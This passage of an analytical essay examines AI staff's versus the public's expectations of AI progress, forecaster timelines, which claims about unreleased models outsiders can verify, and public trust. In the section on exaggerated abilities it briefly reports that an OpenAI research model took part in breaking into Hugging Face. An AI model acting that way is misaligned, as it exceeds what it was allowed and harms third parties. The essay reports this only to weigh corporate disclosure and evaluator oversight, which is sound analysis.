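Legislators could also add evaluators to the list of people to whom staff can disclose with legal protection. Covering anyone who claimed to be an evaluator would be risky, since staff could then pass trade secrets to almost anybody. A narrower rule could cover only evaluators whom the company has already admitted under a confidentiality agreement, and only warnings about dangers that the law already recognises. The company would still be protected against leaks to competitors, and an employee who told METR that a monitor had failed could not legally be fired for it.

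## What the public makes of insiders' knowledge

Few people will read an evaluator's report or hear a warning from an AI company's staff, but many hear that the people who build AI expect it to advance very fast. If staff expect this because they have seen models that nobody else can use, the public can learn something from their expectations. The public can learn much less if these companies attract people who already believed in rapid progress, or if staff believe in it because they stand to gain.

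### Anthropic's survey of its staff and the public

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared what US adults and Anthropic's staff expect from AI. Of the staff who answered, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Yet the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do.

The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from 11 to 23 August 2026, and Anthropic polled 1,334 employees across all its departments from 9 to 12 August. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the full report (Park, 2026), describes the questions. Respondents saw eight tasks, ranging from everyday email to a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and judged when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional. They had to consider only what would be technically possible, not whether companies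 would use AI for the task. All the employees and half the public respondents answered for 2030, and the other half of the public answered for 2027.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (workers only) | 75% |
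| Think AI could handle 80% or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The growth figures aren't forecasts by the respondents. Sacher and colleagues calculated them by entering each person's answers into Anthropic's own economic model.

Staff were more than twice as likely as other workplace users to report very large time savings, although the two groups agree on what AI can do in general. Some of the gap in reported savings must come from their jobs, since an AI company employs far more programmers than the average workplace.

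Anthropic surveyed its own employees, chose the questions and published the results. Staff may answer their employer's poll differently from a stranger's, and Anthropic did not weight their answers. The public sample is also flawed because it consists of people who signed up to an online panel. Public respondents, unlike staff, could answer "don't know", and Sacher and colleagues left those answers out. Between 12% and 21% of the public sample chose that option, depending on the question. Counting those answers would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%.

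None of this could plausibly close the gap. Even if only half of Anthropic's staff had responded, and the other half thought like the public, 65% of all staff would still expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. When Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults the same questions from 17 to 24 September, the public's figure had risen to 44%, still less than half the staff's.

### Why staff expect more

Some staff were already using Model 2 when they answered the poll, two days or more before Anthropic publicly disclosed it. If unreleased models were the main reason for their high expectations, staff should also have rated current AI much higher than the public did, and they largely did not. Model 2 was also only about a month of progress ahead of Mythos 5, which is a small lead compared with a disagreement about the next four years.

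The agreement about present abilities doesn't completely rule out this explanation. Staff may have been thinking only of the products on sale when they answered, and some members of the public may have guessed. In late 2025, 75% of Americans told Anthropic (2026) that AI was at least as good as people at research, though only about 6% used it every day both at work and at home.

Staff also use AI much more than most people do, and they have watched it improve firsthand. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents there worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Zhou (2026) reports in *How AI Is Reshaping Work* that Anthropic's non-technical staff each used AI for coding about twice a month in August 2025 and 90 times a month in May 2026. People who have experienced that change will probably expect more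 from the next four years than people who have only seen their chatbot get slightly better at writing letters over the past year.

Sacher and colleagues favour this kind of explanation. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups seem to reason similarly from different experiences. But outsiders can get much of this experience too, since any software company can pay for many agents. Comparing Anthropic's engineers with engineers at such a company would show how much the unreleased models add.

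People who use AI more don't always expect more upheaval. Americans who use AI at work every day are less worried about job losses than those who don't use it at all (54% compared with 70%). Anthropic suggests that hands-on experience may teach people to work with AI and show them its limits.

The second explanation is that people who expect rapid progress choose to work at Anthropic. This easily fits the agreement about present abilities, because two people can agree on what a model can do now and disagree completely about what AI will be able to do in 2030. The one who expects more has more reason to apply for a job there. Some of these people may join because they fear what AI will do.

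Anthropic could test this by surveying recruits on their first day and again a year later. Suppose 80% of them already expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 when they arrived. Then 41 points of the 52-point gap between staff and the public would have existed before the recruits used any internal model, and the public would have little reason to think the 91% reflected inside knowledge. Applicants who turned down a job would also make a useful comparison.

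Staff may also gain from the belief, especially if they own shares in the company. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) noted that Anthropic "has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary". The agreement about present abilities is slight evidence against this explanation, since an employee who wanted to promote the company would presumably praise its current products too. The evidence is only slight because exaggerating what AI will do in 2030 is safer than exaggerating what it does today. The belief is also uncomfortable for many staff, who expect AI to be able to do most of their work within four years, though a large shareholding might make up for that.

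Comparing insiders with external evaluators would help test this. METR's staff and the testers at UK AISI have used unreleased models but don't work for the companies that sell them. If their expectations matched those of Anthropic's staff, financial interest would look less important. But the evaluators also chose to work on AI, so the comparison would not rule out selection. Another test would be to pay staff for accurate forecasts on questions with answers due within a year, so that wishful thinking would lose them money.

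For now, heavy daily use and selection explain the gap better than secret models do. Financial interest may contribute, but the survey can't show how much.

### What outside forecasters expect

People who study AI without working for its developers also tend to expect more of it than the public does, but less than the companies' leaders do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey held from 20 April to 11 May. The panel included AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions).

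The institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Because both dates assume that AGI arrives this century, the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance of it by 2050.

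The 2050 date and Anthropic's 2030 date are not directly comparable, because the two groups answered different questions. An AI could make one brilliant discovery in biology long before it could outdo almost every lawyer, accountant and manager at an acceptable price, so one person could consistently give both answers.

The institute also asked experts, superforecasters and the public when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. This allows a fairer comparison because all three groups answered the same question. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Superforecasters aren't chosen for working in AI, yet they expected the fastest progress, so a person can expect rapid progress without access to secret models or a stake in an AI company.

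Some of these forecasts already look slow. The panel's median forecasts for the best result on that measure by the end of 2026 were between 3 and 3.5 hours. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported an earlier round, in which the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is 4 percentage points a year. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, that was found with Claude. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day.

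The companies' leaders were more accurate about mathematics, but that doesn't prove them right about everything else. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that they predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, while the average expert saw only a 23% chance that 2030 would closely resemble a scenario of such rapid progress. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports another Forecasting Research Institute finding, that about 80% of each group surveyed expected the end of 2030 to look much like 2026.

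Most Americans are uneasy about the present pace of AI, even though they expect less from it than insiders do. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that in February 2026, 63% of US adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it too slow. AP-NORC's October poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), had a similar result. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 42% of the public expected AI to be good for the US over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts.

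*We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes AI as underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory. That is a reasonable impression for someone who uses a chatbot at work and reads about models that only AI companies' staff can use. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes had cooled after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* that over 7,300 adults gave AI an overall score of 42 out of 100 in October.

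### Which claims an outsider can check

Outsiders can check an insider's claim if the company can release the evidence without releasing the model. In October 2026 Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refutes two standard assumptions in theoretical computer science. One concerns 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Simple methods take time that grows with the square of the list's length, and the assumption was that no method could lower that exponent of 2. The other assumption was similar but concerned finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, with an exponent of 3. The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995.

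An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two authors simplified and strengthened it. For a list of a million numbers, the lower exponent cuts the running time by only about 1%, ignoring overheads, so nobody would discover the result by timing programs. But any specialist can go through the proof line by line without using the model.

Readers can't tell from a correct proof how many other problems the model failed to solve, or how much help it had. If a company published its one success out of 1,000 attempts, the proof would still be valid, but the model would be much less impressive.

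| Claim about an unreleased model | What an outsider needs to check it | Can the public check it? |
|---|---|---|
| It proved a theorem | The proof | Yes |
| It did so without human help | Full records of the attempt | Only if the company publishes them |
| It finds unknown flaws in software | The flaws, confirmed by the software's makers | Usually only after the makers fix them |
| It makes the company's research twice as fast | Internal records and interviews | No, though an embedded evaluator can partly check it |
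| It is too dangerous to release | Tests of the model with reduced safeguards | No, though an invited tester can |
| It is safe | Long testing, and records of training, monitoring and use | No, and an invited tester can check it only in part |

Claims that a model is dangerous or safe are hard to check, for different reasons. One successful attempt can show that a model can do something dangerous, but the most convincing example, such as working instructions for a biological weapon, is also the one a company should never publish. Examples can't show that a model is safe, because a model that has behaved well in every case so far may still fail in the next. To accept either claim, the public has to rely on someone who has used the model and is free to report what they found.

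Outsiders can sometimes test a claim about a model by waiting until the company releases the model or an open-weight one catches up. They may never be able to test a claim about an internal-only model such as Model 2. They can also check a forecast later if it includes a date and a measurable result. OpenAI's expectation that other models would "soon" match the hacking abilities behind the July break-in would have been much more useful with a date.

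### Exaggerated abilities and understated risks

Many people suspect that companies exaggerate what their unreleased models can do to attract money. A company can describe an unreleased model however it likes, because customers cannot use it and check. Even a warning can work as advertising, because calling a model too dangerous to sell implies that it is very capable. OpenAI's early caution over GPT-2, for example, proved unnecessary.

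The recent evidence mostly suggests that companies aren't inventing these abilities. Outsiders have checked the proofs. OpenAI's research model did take part in breaking into Hugging Face, and the incident brought the company a lawsuit, so it is unlikely to have been advertising. METR estimated a larger speedup in Anthropic's research than Anthropic had reported publicly. Companies may still exaggerate what these abilities will lead to. An AI that proves theorems won't necessarily double the size of the economy, and nobody can yet check whether it will.

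The opposite suspicion is that companies understate the risks they know about. Disclosing a risk can bring lawsuits, stricter laws and a delayed release, while an investor may never ask about it. This suspicion has better evidence behind it. Anthropic's public Risk Report sounded more confident than the private version that research had not yet doubled in speed. Google had known since July about incidents in outside tests but did not confirm them until September. Neither case shows that a company lied, but both show how much a company can leave out or tone down without saying anything false.

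The same company can talk up its models' abilities to investors and play down their risks to regulators. But it can't fully separate the two accounts, because some abilities also create risks. A model that can do most of a researcher's work, for example, may also be able to speed up the development of its successors, which Anthropic's safety policy treats as a danger. A reader who sees a bold claim about ability in a launch announcement can check the risk report for the corresponding danger, and has reason to be suspicious if it isn't there.

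Believing only the statements that seem to hurt the company making them often works, as when Anthropic published a survey showing how little Americans trust AI companies. It works badly for claims that a model is dangerous, which lose the company some sales but may impress investors. The company's motive doesn't show whether such a claim is true, so the public needs evidence from someone who has seen the model and has less to gain.

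### Trust that a company has earned

In a survey of 51,993 Americans that Anthropic published in June 2026, 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution in the survey. By comparison, 20% trusted the federal government and 43% trusted independent experts. YouGov collected the answers in November and December 2025, before the security incidents of summer 2026.

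Respondents also chose the three measures they thought would best ensure AI serves humanity's interests. Making companies legally liable for harm came first, with 47%, followed by putting safety ahead of growth, with 44%. "Independent watchdogs with real power" got 29%. The 29% figure probably understates support for outside testing, because a person could want watchdogs and still prefer three other measures. But the watchdogs described in the question would have more power than today's evaluators have.

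Seventy-one per cent wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, as did 74% of the heaviest AI users. In a poll covered by BusinessGhana's *As more Americans adopt AI tools fewer say they can trust the results*, two-thirds said businesses aren't transparent enough about their AI use, and the same share said the government does too little to regulate AI. People who doubt that businesses are open about their AI use will probably also doubt that they are open about a model's dangers, though the two kinds of transparency are different.

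Companies could respond to these figures by trying to raise trust, but more trust is an improvement only if the company deserves it. One test is whether the trust would disappear if the company behaved badly. Suppose a developer advertises that independent experts have tested its model. Many readers would be reassured, since they trust experts almost three times as much as AI companies. But they probably don't imagine that the company chose the experts and could have blocked their report. Factories in Gujarat also chose their own auditors, and those auditors produced reassuring reports too.

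Distrust of AI companies can be as poorly informed as trust. Someone who dismisses every warning from an AI company as marketing will also dismiss the accurate ones. Like someone who believes every system card, they would not change their mind if the evidence changed.

Polls like these can't show whether outside audits would raise trust, or whether the trust would be deserved. A survey experiment could. Researchers would randomly assign people to read one of four accounts of the same model:

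- the company's own statement that the model is safe;
- a clean result from a week of black-box testing, in a report the company had to approve;
- a clean result from months of work with internal records, in a report the evaluator was free to publish;
- a report from the same longer evaluation that describes a serious fault.

Everyone would then rate how safe they thought the model was. If the two clean results raised trust equally, readers would be responding to the word "independent" and ignoring how much access the evaluator had. A company could then gain as much public trust from the cheaper test. If readers of the critical report trusted the company less than readers of its own statement did, companies would have a reason to avoid thorough evaluations unless the law required them.
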